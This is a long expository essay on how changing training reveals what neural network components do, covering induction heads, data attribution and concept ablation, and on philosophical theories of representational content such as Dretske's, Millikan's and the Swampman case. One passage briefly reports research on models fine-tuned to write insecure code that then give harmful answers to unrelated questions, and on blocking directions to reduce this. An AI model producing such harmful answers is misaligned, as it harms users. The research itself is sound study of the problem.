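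Suppose a model trained without reflexives can no longer choose between "himself" and "herself". It may no longer represent the subject's gender. It may still represent the gender, which it could learn from sentences like "The boy hurt his knee", but not use it to choose the reflexive. Or it may represent the gender and use it correctly, but fail because another part of the network now favours the wrong word. All three would produce the same errors on minimal pairs.

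If the behaviour survives retraining without certain examples, those examples may still have shaped how the original model produces it. One model might accept "a beautiful five days" because it has seen similar phrases, and another because it has learned from "a few days" that an amount can count as a single unit. The two models could give identical answers while relying on different internal states.

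Effects that spread from one phenomenon to another are ambiguous in the same way. Dai and colleagues found that removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average for others in the same grammatical category, but by only 0.4 points for those in different categories. The related phenomena may share an internal representation, or models may just learn them from some of the same sentences.

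Researchers can narrow down these possibilities by probing and patching both models, or by tracing the effect of training examples to particular components. Misra and Mahowald suggest editing a model's representations as a substitute for retraining that takes less compute, but warn that editing may not remove all of the targeted knowledge. Retraining also lets the model learn the behaviour another way from whatever evidence remains, which an edited model has no chance to do.

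## Can changes made during training show what a representation does?

Retraining on altered data can change every part of a network at once. Researchers can be more selective by interfering with one component during training and checking which abilities fail to develop. Many of these experiments study induction heads, because researchers know what these heads compute and can watch them form early in training.

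### Induction heads and in-context learning

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, the head attends to the token that followed the first "Harry" and raises the score of "Potter". Like the induction heads in the indirect-object circuit, it relies on a previous token head in an earlier layer. To find induction heads, researchers give a model a random series of tokens followed by a copy of the same series. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first.

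In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to do better on later parts, without any change to its weights. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model may answer "Cairo". *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) calls such tasks abstractive, because the answer doesn't appear in the prompt. In extractive tasks, the answer is in the prompt, so copying it can be enough.

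In 2022, Olsson and colleagues observed that in-context learning improves abruptly at about the time induction heads form. They suggested that the heads are responsible for much of this learning. But the heads and the improvement could appear together without one causing the other, so later researchers intervened in training.

### Fixing part of the computation

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small transformers with two attention layers. Each input showed two labelled handwritten characters, then repeated one of them, and the network had to give its label. The labels changed at random between inputs, so the network had to look them up in context. For a long time it guessed between the two labels, then its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

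Removing the strongest second-layer head from the trained network lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single second-layer head barely affected it. Singh and colleagues then repeated the training with only one of the eight second-layer heads switched on from the start. Whichever head they chose, the network still learned the task, but more slowly, so having several induction heads sped up learning but wasn't necessary for it.

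They also used clamping, which fixes chosen activations at suitable values throughout training so that the network never has to learn the step that produces them. They divided the task into three steps: recording the previous token, matching the repeated character, and copying its label. When only matching or only copying was left to learn, the network learned it gradually, without the long plateau.

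A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why the full network improves so suddenly. Suppose the output is the product abc, the target is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Training then raises a at a rate proportional to

bc(1 − abc).

If all three start at 0.1, this is about 0.01. If we clamp b and c at 1, it is 0.9, about 90 times as high. Each part is of little use until the others work, so all three improve slowly at first and then rapidly together.

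Clamping also showed that adding characters to the data slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding labels slowed copying but not matching. These results explain how induction heads form in a task designed to require them, but they don't show how much a language model depends on them.

### Penalising a pattern of attention

Researchers can also discourage a component from forming by adding a penalty to the training loss. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this with BERT, in which some attention heads focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. They trained BERT with the loss

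L = L_words + λ Σ γ(i, j),

where L_words is the usual word-prediction loss, the sum covers pairs of grammatically related words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ suppresses this syntactic attention and a negative λ encourages it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 training steps. Chance on BLiMP's grammatical minimal pairs is 50%, and GLUE tests language understanding after further training.

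| Syntactic attention | Word-prediction loss | BLiMP (%) | GLUE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74 | 74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74 | 59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67 | 69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75 | 74 |

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. Their results support a weaker claim, because models with syntactic attention suppressed kept about 70% of the ordinary models' margin over chance. Encouraging syntactic attention didn't improve grammar. The penalty also discourages every head from attending to grammatically related words, so it could impair other ways of using those words as well as the specialised heads.

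The effect also depended on timing. Suppressing syntactic attention briefly did no harm and may have helped slightly, although the advantage faded with longer training. After prolonged suppression, syntactic attention never rose sharply as it usually does, even once the penalty had stopped. The worst models came from lifting the penalty at around step 6,000, just as the suppressed networks were adopting an alternative strategy. Ablating a trained network can't reveal this dependence on timing.

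### Tracing a head to its training data

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) adapted influence functions to estimate how each training sample affects an induction head's tendency to copy repeated tokens, using only that head's weights. They studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, over the part of training in which induction heads form.

They then repeated that stretch with altered data. In the deletion runs, the models did not learn from the most influential samples, which made up at most 10% of the total. In the duplication runs, the models saw extra copies of influential samples. Control runs deleted or duplicated the same number of random samples.

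Deleting influential samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, duplicating those samples made the heads form faster, and the random changes had little effect. Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, or the same few letters repeated. Chen, Luo and Pan also generated artificial text with similar patterns, and adding it raised head scores by about 10% to 16% at all four model sizes. These results are strong evidence that repetitive text speeds up the formation of induction heads.

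Chen, Luo and Pan also describe the deleted samples as necessary for the heads to develop, but their results show that these influential samples affect when the heads form and that the heads can form without them. The models trained with deletions eventually reached head scores similar to those of the models trained with duplicates. The heads also continued to strengthen even when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples in part of the training.

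To measure in-context learning, they subtracted the average loss on the first 50 tokens of a text from the loss on the 500th. A more negative score means the model benefits more from the extra context. Deleting the influential samples worsened this score and duplicating them improved it, matching the changes in the heads. They call this "direct causal evidence" that induction heads and in-context learning are linked, but acknowledge that hidden confounders are possible.

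### Whether the data act through the heads

The experiment shows that the data affect both the induction heads and in-context learning, but not that the heads affect in-context learning. Repetitive text might train induction heads and, separately, train MLPs or other heads to use context. Deleting that text would then impair both the induction heads and in-context learning, even if the induction heads contributed nothing to in-context learning. By Woodward's standard, deleting data is not an intervention on the heads, because it can affect in-context learning without going through them.

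Random deletions can't rule out this common cause. They show that losing the same amount of data isn't enough to produce the effect, but random samples contain less of the repetition that might strengthen both routes. Duplicating data has the same problem, since the extra repetition could strengthen both.

The score for in-context learning raises a further doubt. Şahin and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on ordinary text but ignored errors on the 31.7% of tokens that completed a pair already seen in the same text. After 5,000 steps, the model continued repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model and 93.5% for one trained while ignoring errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

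Even so, it did about as well as the ordinary model on 34 abstractive tasks, averaging 19.5% compared with 20.6%. It did better when the examples in the prompt never included the right answer, scoring 22.1% compared with 15.1%. All of these scores are low, and the main comparison used one seed per model, although two further seeds showed similar trends. The results suggest that abstractive in-context learning doesn't require many strong induction heads.

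However, this model seemed to get worse at in-context learning during training, as measured by a score very similar to the one in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. The difference from the ordinary model disappeared when Şahin and colleagues measured the score only on tokens that copying can't predict. The usual score therefore mostly measures copying, so it isn't surprising that it rises and falls with heads that copy.

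Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added repetition to the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters by inserting random 20-token sequences, each followed by an exact copy. They kept the amount of computation fixed. In the two smaller sizes, induction activity appeared in earlier layers than usual, but in-context learning didn't consistently improve. At 1 billion parameters, the models trained only on natural text had more induction heads and did better on simple tasks such as capitalising words. More repetition therefore doesn't guarantee better in-context learning, although the inserted sequences also displaced natural text, which may have hidden a benefit.

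### Intervening on the head itself

To test whether the head matters, researchers need to change it separately from the data. They could train a model without the repetitive samples, clamp one head to the attention pattern it would have learned from them, and see whether in-context learning recovers. Or they could keep the data the same and prevent the heads from forming.

*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) comes closest to the second test. They trained two-layer GPT-2 models on ordinary text with a penalty for induction-like attention, which they calculated on separate sequences of repeated random tokens. Even the highest prefix-matching score stayed near zero, and the in-context learning score was lower than without the penalty. The models with and without the penalty learned from the same text, so a lack of repetitive training text can't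 explain the difference.

This is better evidence for the heads' role than deleting data provides, but Aoyama and Wilcox also compared the loss on early and late tokens, so their score probably reflects copying more than abstractive learning. The penalty may also have disrupted training in other ways. The penalised models briefly predicted later tokens worse than earlier ones at about the point when the heads would normally have formed. Penalising an unrelated attention pattern would help show how much of the effect was specific to induction.

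Experiments on finished models suggest that induction heads are not the only components that contribute to copying and in-context learning. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the strongest induction head from Pythia-160M harmed copying more than removing random heads did. But across the models tested, removing the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. Ablations in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) suggest that in-context learning depends more on function vector heads, which encode the task shown in the examples. The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), which have a built-in copying component, copied better than ordinary models despite having 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15, so copying ability doesn't always rise with the number of induction heads.

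In their retrained models, Sabry and Belz also ablated the 2% of heads in each layer with the strongest induction activity and, as a control, the same number of random heads. The table shows the percentage change in the score on simple in-context tasks.

| Parameters | Natural text, induction heads removed | Natural text, random heads removed | Added repetition, induction heads removed | Added repetition, random heads removed |
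|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

In every model, removing the induction heads did more harm than removing random ones. Sabry and Belz also conclude that models trained only on natural text depended more on these heads, perhaps because added repetition creates backups. The evidence for this difference is mixed. If we subtract the effect of removing random heads, the 0.5-billion-parameter models show the opposite pattern, losing 10.4 points with natural text and 14.1 with added repetition. The smallest model improved by 17% after random heads were removed, which also suggests that these measurements are noisy.

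Researchers can also copy a head from one stage of training to another. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did this for the indirect-object task, in which the model should choose the name that isn't repeated. Early in training, Pythia models prefer the wrong name, and Pythia-160M's accuracy falls to 31.7%. A head that lowers the repeated name's score develops later. Copying this head's final weights into the early model produced 35% to 68% of the eventual improvement in the logit difference, depending on the model's size. The rest of the early model stayed the same, so this isolates the head's contribution much better than changing the data would. The figure may still differ from the head's contribution in the finished model, because the other components hadn't yet adapted to it.

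The same internal state can also have opposite effects at different stages of training. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name with random vectors of the same length. This raised the logit difference from −0.75 to 0.17 early in Pythia-160M's training, but lowered it from 3.79 to −0.34 in the finished model. Intervening on a finished network therefore doesn't necessarily show what a state did while the network was learning.

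These experiments leave the argument in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* incomplete. Completing it would require intervening on the head in models trained with and without the influential samples, for example by transplanting the head from one model to the other. Showing that the effect extends beyond copying would also require a score based on abstractive tasks.

### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

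Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a smaller and narrower dataset, and can have effects well beyond the examples in that dataset. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) tried to find the examples responsible for such side effects. They estimated how each of 200 training examples changed the relation between a Llama model's internal features and its tendency to refuse requests. Leaving out examples that mainly affected unintended features raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. But this too changes the data, so it doesn't show that the features themselves caused the improvement.

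A more direct method is to leave the data unchanged and ablate a concept's direction at every step of fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the new task without using that direction.

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) blocked directions linked to unwanted concepts during fine-tuning, a method they call concept ablation fine-tuning. In one test, they used models that learn to write insecure code and then also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Blocking the directions made these answers about ten times rarer without worsening performance on the training task. Because the data stayed the same, the difference must come from the blocking, which suggests that the harmful behaviour normally develops through these directions. But a direction can carry more than the concept researchers associate with it, so they also need to compare the result with blocking random directions. A model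 may also need a direction to learn a behaviour but not to produce it afterwards. Testing whether it does requires ablating the direction in a model fine-tuned without the block.

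## Does the meaning of an internal state depend on how it was learned?

Suppose an image classifier has a direction whose reading is high for photographs of both mice and shrews, and raising the reading makes the network answer "mouse". The direction may represent only mice, in which case the network misrepresents every shrew, or it may represent both animals, in which case the state is accurate and later layers make the mistake when they turn it into an answer. Probing and patching on these photographs would give the same results either way. Some philosophers think that what the state represents depends on what it carried information about when the system learned to rely on it.

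### The problem of error

The simplest causal theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, can't be right because it makes misrepresentation impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The paper caused the state that cats normally cause, so according to the theory the state means "cat or crumpled paper", and the person has made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to every apparent error. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory produces contents joined by "or".

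Replacing causes with correlations doesn't help. If N is the occurrence of the state, then

P(mouse or shrew | N) ≥ P(mouse | N).

If a mouse is present in 90% of the cases where a state is active and a shrew in another 8%, the category "mouse or shrew" is present in 98%. A theory that takes the best-correlated category as the state's meaning will therefore never count a response to a shrew as an error. The XNOR network raised the same difficulty, because once the causal model included the network's exception, no case counted as misrepresentation by its state.

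A thought can have causes that it isn't about, even when the thinker makes no error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which can make someone think of dogs, though the thought is not about the question. When a person sees a dog, the retinal image helps cause the thought, but the thought is about the dog.

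### Dretske's theory

Dretske began with a strict notion of indication. In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a state N indicates a condition F if, given suitable background conditions,

P(F | N) = 1.

A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells. If squirrels started pressing the buttons, the ringing would no longer indicate this. A signal can indicate a condition without being caused by it, since the two may have a common cause, but the connection can't be a coincidence. Representations can be wrong, but a signal can't indicate a condition that is absent, so representing must involve more than indicating.

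Dretske's later work added the idea of a function. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if disease prevents it from doing so. In the same way, a state could have the function of indicating F and fail to perform it. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that learning can give a state such a function. Imagine a young fox in a field where the only small animals are mice:

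1. A state N occurs in the fox's brain only when a mouse is near, so N indicates mice.
2. The fox sometimes pounces when N occurs, and gets a meal.
3. The reward strengthens the link from N to pouncing. This happens because N indicates mice. If N had occurred at random, pouncing in response to it would rarely have paid off.
4. N thereby acquires the function of indicating mice, since that is why learning gave it control of the pounce.
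5. The fox moves to a wood where shrews live, and a shrew produces N. N still has the function of indicating mice, but no mouse is there, so N misrepresents the shrew.

The fox can make this error because the content of its internal state comes from the conditions in which it learned, which can differ from those in which it now acts. Dretske's 1981 theory also relied on a learning period, but the 1988 version adds that the state must control movement. He calls the learning a structuring cause of the later pounces and distinguishes it from the event that triggers each one.

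### Where the content remains unsettled

Fodor objected that the absence of shrews from the field doesn't settle what the fox learned. If a shrew had wandered in on the last day of learning, the shrew would have produced N too. So we could equally say that the fox learned to detect mice or shrews, and that it makes no mistake in the wood. When there is a human teacher, we could appeal to what the teacher wanted the pupil to learn, but that explains the content of the pupil's state by the content of the teacher's intention. Fodor also doubted that there is any principled moment at which learning ends and errors become possible.

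Dretske worried about a different ambiguity, over what a state has the function of indicating. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their habitat leads down to the low-oxygen sediment where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. If the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they have misrepresented it, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked correctly.

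In 1986 Dretske proposed that an internal state has a definite content only if the system can learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If a fox can always learn another sign of mice, such as a smell or a sound, there is no fixed list of signs that its state could stand for instead of mice. Loewer replied that the list is complete when the animal dies. For a network whose weights stay fixed after training, the list would presumably be complete when training stops. Dretske later dropped the learning requirement for content in general, but kept it for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

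Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, describes the remaining problem for Dretske's theory as a dilemma. If indication requires a perfect correlation during learning, the theory can assign definite contents, but few real animals would qualify, because they make mistakes while they learn and many never stop learning. If a weaker correlation is enough, an internal state correlates to some degree with many things at once. A bird's feeding response may correlate with houseflies, flies, prey, and small dark moving specks, all of which have some connection with reward. Even a perfect correlation does not seem to fix a definite content, since a state that perfectly indicates mice also perfectly indicates "mice or shrews".

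### Functions from selection and from feedback

In Ruth Millikan's theory, first published in 1984, what a state represents depends on the systems that use it. A frog darts its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. The state that triggers this helped earlier frogs survive only when it led them to food, so according to Millikan it represents frog food, and a frog that snaps at an inedible pellet is in error. The state need not have been reliable, as long as food was there often enough for the frogs to benefit.

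Fodor replied that where flies and small dark moving things always occur together, evolution favours a frog that detects flies and a frog that detects small dark moving things equally. Defenders of the theory answer that selection depends on causes. Hearts make a thumping sound as well as pumping blood, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so thumping isn't a function of the heart. This answer rules out mere side effects, but the frog is a harder case, because detecting something small and dark and then swallowing food were both steps in the process that kept frogs alive.

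Neander disagreed with Millikan. She argued that a frog's visual system can't detect nutrients, and that natural selection can't favour a sensitivity no frog ever had. On her view, the state represents something small, dark and moving, so the frog is right about the pellet. The state misrepresents only in cases such as brain damage, when the frog may snap at an experimenter's hand.

The two theories also disagree about the kimu, creatures that Pietroski invented as an objection to Millikan. A mutation gives some of these colour-blind creatures a brain state that red things produce. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it protects them from the snorf. Millikan accepts that the state means "fewer snorf this way", even though a kimu may never have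 seen a snorf and would eagerly join a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag there. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, that the state means "red".

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) widens the range of histories that can give an internal state its meaning. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that Shea looks for processes that make a behaviour persist because of what it achieves. These include natural selection, learning from feedback, and the survival of an individual whose behaviour helps to keep it alive. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour.

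Feedback during training can settle what an internal state means in some cases where correlation can't. Suppose the classifier's training set contains shrews labelled "not a mouse". Training then penalises the answer "mouse" for shrews, so if the network still gives that answer for a few of them, those are errors by the standard that shaped it. But if the training set contains no shrews, the training history doesn't determine whether the state means "mouse" or "mouse or shrew". And if the labellers mistook shrews for mice, training reinforced the answer "mouse" for both animals.

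Even in the first case, the labels directly set a standard only for the network's answers. The direction inside it might stand for small furry animals in general, and later layers might separate mice from shrews. To decide what the direction stands for, we need evidence about what the later layers use it for, as well as the history of the labels.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him, called Swampman. Davidson's friends would notice no difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything, so nothing in him has the kind of function these theories require for content. According to them, he therefore has no beliefs at all. Many people find this so implausible that they reject the theories.

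The equivalent for a neural network would be a set of random starting weights that happened to match a trained model's exactly. A copy of the trained model's file wouldn't count, because its weights come from the original's training. Every probe, ablation and patch would give the same result on both networks. If content requires a history of selection or learning, only the trained network represents anything, and no experiment on the finished networks could show which one that is.

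Dretske accepted the result and tried to make it seem less strange by imagining another freak storm that assembles a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel in a junkyard. The duplicate's fuel gauge doesn't move when the amount of fuel changes. Nobody designed the gauge to measure fuel, so it hasn't failed to do anything, even though we might want to call it broken. Dretske thought we should correct our intuition about Swampman in the same way.

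*Teleosemantics and Swampman* accepts the result too, and starts from a case that most people would grant: Swampman can't have thoughts about Davidson's mother, because he has never met her. The paper extends this to all his concepts by comparing the brain to a machine that makes scale models from moulds. A model of a hat represents the particular hat that shaped it, but if a faulty machine produces a blob that happens to look like Elvis, the blob doesn't represent him. Swampman's brain still matches his surroundings well enough that we can predict his behaviour by treating him as if he had beliefs. If he and Davidson were both on another planet, though, we could say which of Davidson's judgements were false but would have no basis for calling any of Swampman's false. The comparison depends on a specific theory of how the cerebral cortex learns, and the paper acknowledges that this theory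 could be wrong.

Millikan and Neander instead deny that the intuition is evidence. Philosophers often imagine a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up, and most agree that it wouldn't be water, whatever people thought on first seeing it. Similarly, if the best theory of actual thoughts turns out to be historical, Swampman's states only resemble thoughts. This reply is reasonable, but it is only as strong as the theory's account of ordinary cases, and frogs and kimu are still problems for the theory. Consciousness is another problem. If Swampman's brain gives him a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that looks like a state with content. Dretske avoided this problem by denying that Swampman is conscious.

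Shea loosens the historical condition instead. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains that he accepts that Swampman has no settled contents at first, but thinks he acquires them by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback. The strange result is then temporary, and a system doesn't need an evolutionary past to have contents. This matters for neural networks, which did not evolve.

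### Theories that do without the past

Fodor's own solution to the problem of error, known as asymmetric dependence, concerns how the causes of a state depend on one another now. A state means "mouse" if:

- it is a law that mice cause the state;
- anything else that causes it does so only because mice do, and not the other way round;
- this dependence holds at the present time, and isn't just a matter of which link came first.

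Shrews produce the fox's state because they look like mice. If mice no longer produced it, shrews wouldn't either, but if shrews no longer produced it, mice still could. The state therefore means "mouse", and the fox is in error when a shrew produces it. Swampman's states could meet these conditions from the start.

One objection is that the one-way dependence disappears when a system can't tell two things apart. If the fox can't distinguish mice from shrews, breaking either link breaks the other, and the theory implies that the state means neither. Another objection is that electrodes could produce the same brain state whether or not mice do. Activation patching raises the same problem in a network, because an experimenter can write in a state that no longer has any connection with mice. Critics also ask why the shrew link should depend on the mouse link, and suspect that the only explanation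 is that the state already means "mouse".

Other theories define a state's content by its causal role in the system, especially its role in inference. This works well for "and", whose meaning seems to consist entirely in which conclusions it allows. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that it can't work for words like "dog", because indefinitely many coherent systems of concepts are possible, and something other than their internal relations has to connect one of them to the actual world.

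Structural correspondence is a more promising candidate. On a map, distances between marks mirror distances between places. Studies of language models such as BERT have found a similar correspondence, in which names of similar colours produce similar activations. But a match alone is not enough, because matches are easy to find. The neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour, and some pattern in those differences probably mirrors something outside, yet nobody would say that the brain thereby represents it. Williams therefore requires that later processing respond to the internal relations, and that the system's success depend on how well those relations match the thing represented.

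The second requirement still depends on history, because Williams uses Shea's account to say what counts as success for a system. A structural theory of this kind therefore isn't a full alternative to a historical one. Landau and Keren make a related criticism of the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which holds that large models' internal states grow more alike because the models all approximate the same underlying reality. The measured similarity shows that two models organise their inputs in similar ways, but not what either model's states are about.

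Buckner argues that a state's content depends on future learning. The content is whatever the system tends to track better over time as it responds to its own prediction errors. Suppose a fox confuses shrews with mice, but would gradually stop doing so because shrews taste foul. Its state already means "mouse", because its corrections would make the state track mice more accurately. If the fox would never learn to treat the two animals differently, there is less reason to call its response to shrews a mistake. The theory allows for errors during learning, which Dretske's strict version could not.

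The implications of Buckner's view for a finished network are less clear. Buckner assigns contents to the states of whole agents that detect and correct their own errors, but a network with fixed weights makes no lasting corrections. Its states might have had content during training and lost it afterwards, or their content might depend on the future the network would have had if training had continued.

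### What training selects for

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is similar enough to natural selection to give a network's states functions. Training keeps weights that reduce prediction error, much as evolution keeps traits that help organisms reproduce. Unlike random mutation, training calculates which way to adjust each weight, but they see no reason why this difference should matter, since both processes create a standard that the system can meet or miss.

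For a language model trained only on text, it is harder to say whether the functions concern the text or the world. Bender and Koller (2020) compared such a model to a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so it seems unable to mean anything by "coconut". Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that most people have never encountered enriched uranium either, but can think about it because of what others have said and written. Indirect contact can therefore be enough, and a chain of causes does lead from uranium, through the people who write about it, to the model. But the chain also passes through the word "uranium", so a state at the end of it might stand for the word, just as the bacteria's magnets might indicate only the magnetic field.

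Williams tries to settle this by asking what training stabilised. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A language model continues "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", which is now false but still the most likely continuation in human writing. Next-token training adjusts the weights according to the word that came next in the text, so it rewards true statements only when the text contains them. Williams concludes that the task of a model with only this training is to produce probable text, so "Warsaw" is still a success.

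A model trained to predict text might still represent the world because doing so helps it predict. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that some grasp of physics would help it predict the words in a physics textbook. In Williams's example, a model imitating someone who is bad at geography might first retrieve the real capital and then change it. But it might instead rely directly on which words tend to occur together.

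Williams proposes separating these possibilities by adjusting a layer's activations to match either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the pairs of words that most often occur together, such as "Australia" and "Sydney". The adjustment that improved performance more would show which correspondence the model exploits. For a model trained only to predict the next token, performance would mean how probable its answers are in human text, not how often they are true.

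An experiment by Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) comes close to this. They used a probe for latitude and longitude to push two models' activations for a city away from its true position, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. This is good evidence that the models use something related to location. But Williams notes that neither model had any training that rewarded truth, so the experiment should have scored the probability of the answers instead of their accuracy. The experiment also had no comparison with patterns of word use.

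Many models are trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and training then favours the answers it scores highly. Raters are often told to prefer honest or truthful answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that RLHF gives a model the function of producing true statements, in addition to its immediate function of predicting tokens. Williams agrees that RLHF can select answers because of their meaning. After RLHF, the answer "Warsaw" could therefore count as a mistake if Poland's capital had moved.

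However, raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If most of them thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would reinforce "Sydney". One could say that the model's function is to state facts, which raters teach it imperfectly, or that its function is to give answers raters approve of. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves describe the direct pressure on these models as favouring plausible or pleasant text. The case that the model's internal states are about the world would be stronger if the reward came from a measurement, such as a thermometer reading, instead of someone's opinion.

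Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can give a model a temporary function. If the prompt pairs several colour words with their numerical codes, the model's next code is right or wrong depending on the actual colour. This is a weaker case, because nothing persists after the prompt. The case also depends on their argument that in-context learning counts as learning.

These arguments mostly concern what the whole model is supposed to do. A direction that tracks the locations of cities may form during next-token training and stay numerically unchanged through RLHF. On the historical view, the direction could still come to represent places instead of patterns in text if RLHF preserved it because it helped the model give true answers. Researchers could look for evidence of this by blocking the direction during RLHF, as in concept ablation fine-tuning, and checking whether the model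 still learned to answer geographical questions truthfully.

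## Can a state's learning history explain what the system does now?

If a state's content depends on its history, a trained network's states can have content that the same states would lack in a network that got the same weights by chance. But both networks give the same output for every input, so it is hard to see how content could help explain what either does.

The argument has four steps:

1. A network's output depends only on its input and its present weights. (If it picks words at random, this is true of their probabilities.)
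2. Two networks can have the same weights but different histories.
3. If content depends on history, matching states in these networks can differ in content.
4. The networks still respond identically to every input, so the difference in content makes no difference to their behaviour.

Philosophers first raised this problem about minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* presents it as a conflict between the claim that only a thing's intrinsic features affect what it causes and the claim that content isn't intrinsic. Intrinsic features are those that don't depend on a thing's surroundings. A soda machine accepts a good enough forged dollar because it responds to the note's size, design and texture, not its origin. Content seems to be irrelevant to behaviour in the same way.

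The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes LePore and Loewer's reply to critics who had argued that if we keep a decision's physical properties and remove its mental ones, the same movement follows. LePore and Loewer answered that this test also works in reverse, because the same decision with different physical properties would normally lead to the same action. This reply is hard to apply to networks. The weights and the input fix the output exactly, but we can infer nothing about the output from knowing that a state means "the light is on" until we know what later layers do with that state.

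Training history affects a network's output by shaping its weights. Once we hold the weights fixed, history seems to make no difference to the output. The same is true of any cause that works entirely through an intermediate step, so this doesn't show that history is irrelevant. In the terms of mediation analysis, training has an indirect effect on the output but no direct effect. The harder question is whether a state's meaning explains anything that the events of training don't already explain.

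### Triggering and structuring causes

An example from *Building Belief* (Stich, 1990) helps explain Dretske's reply. A rat lives in a Skinner box, a cage with a bar and a food dispenser. When the experimenter closes a switch, a light comes on and pressing the bar starts to produce food. Let C be the state of the rat's brain that occurs when the light is on, and M the movement that presses the bar. At first C doesn't cause M. After training it does, and according to Dretske this is because C indicated the light.

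The triggering cause of the trained rat's bar press is the light coming on and producing C. The structuring cause is what happened in training, which explains why C makes the rat press the bar instead of washing its face or doing nothing. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), Dretske compares this distinction to moving a computer mouse. The hand's movement triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

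Dretske also distinguishes behaviour from movement. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) introduces the distinction with two questions, why my arm rose and why I raised it. The first question is about a movement, M. For Dretske, the second is about a process in which an internal state, C, causes M. Biology can explain why M happened, and meaning can explain why C causes M. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of reply a dual explanandum strategy. The two explanations don't compete if they explain different things.

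This lets Dretske accept both claims that seemed to make content irrelevant. In *Mental Causation* (1999), he agrees that meaning is extrinsic and causation intrinsic. He argues that meaning would be irrelevant only if reasons also had to cause the behaviour they explain, and he denies this. Presumably his thought is that C causes the movement but can't cause the whole process of which it is the first part.

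On this reply, the two networks behave alike for different reasons: a certain state leads to a certain output in one network because of its training, and in the other because of a coincidence. Dretske limited this kind of explanation to learning within an individual's life and excluded natural selection among its ancestors. Training changes the weights of the network itself, so in this respect it is more like the rat's learning than like natural selection. *Structural Content* (2004) develops a related view, in which the connections formed by learning carry content. An agent never consults this content when it reasons, but the content still helps explain what the agent does.

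### Whether the meaning comes too late

Ludwig's main objection is that C acquires its meaning too late to explain how its link to M formed. C first indicates the light, then reward links C to pressing, and C has the function that gives it its meaning only after that, when it already causes M. The link is explained by the earlier fact that C indicated the light.

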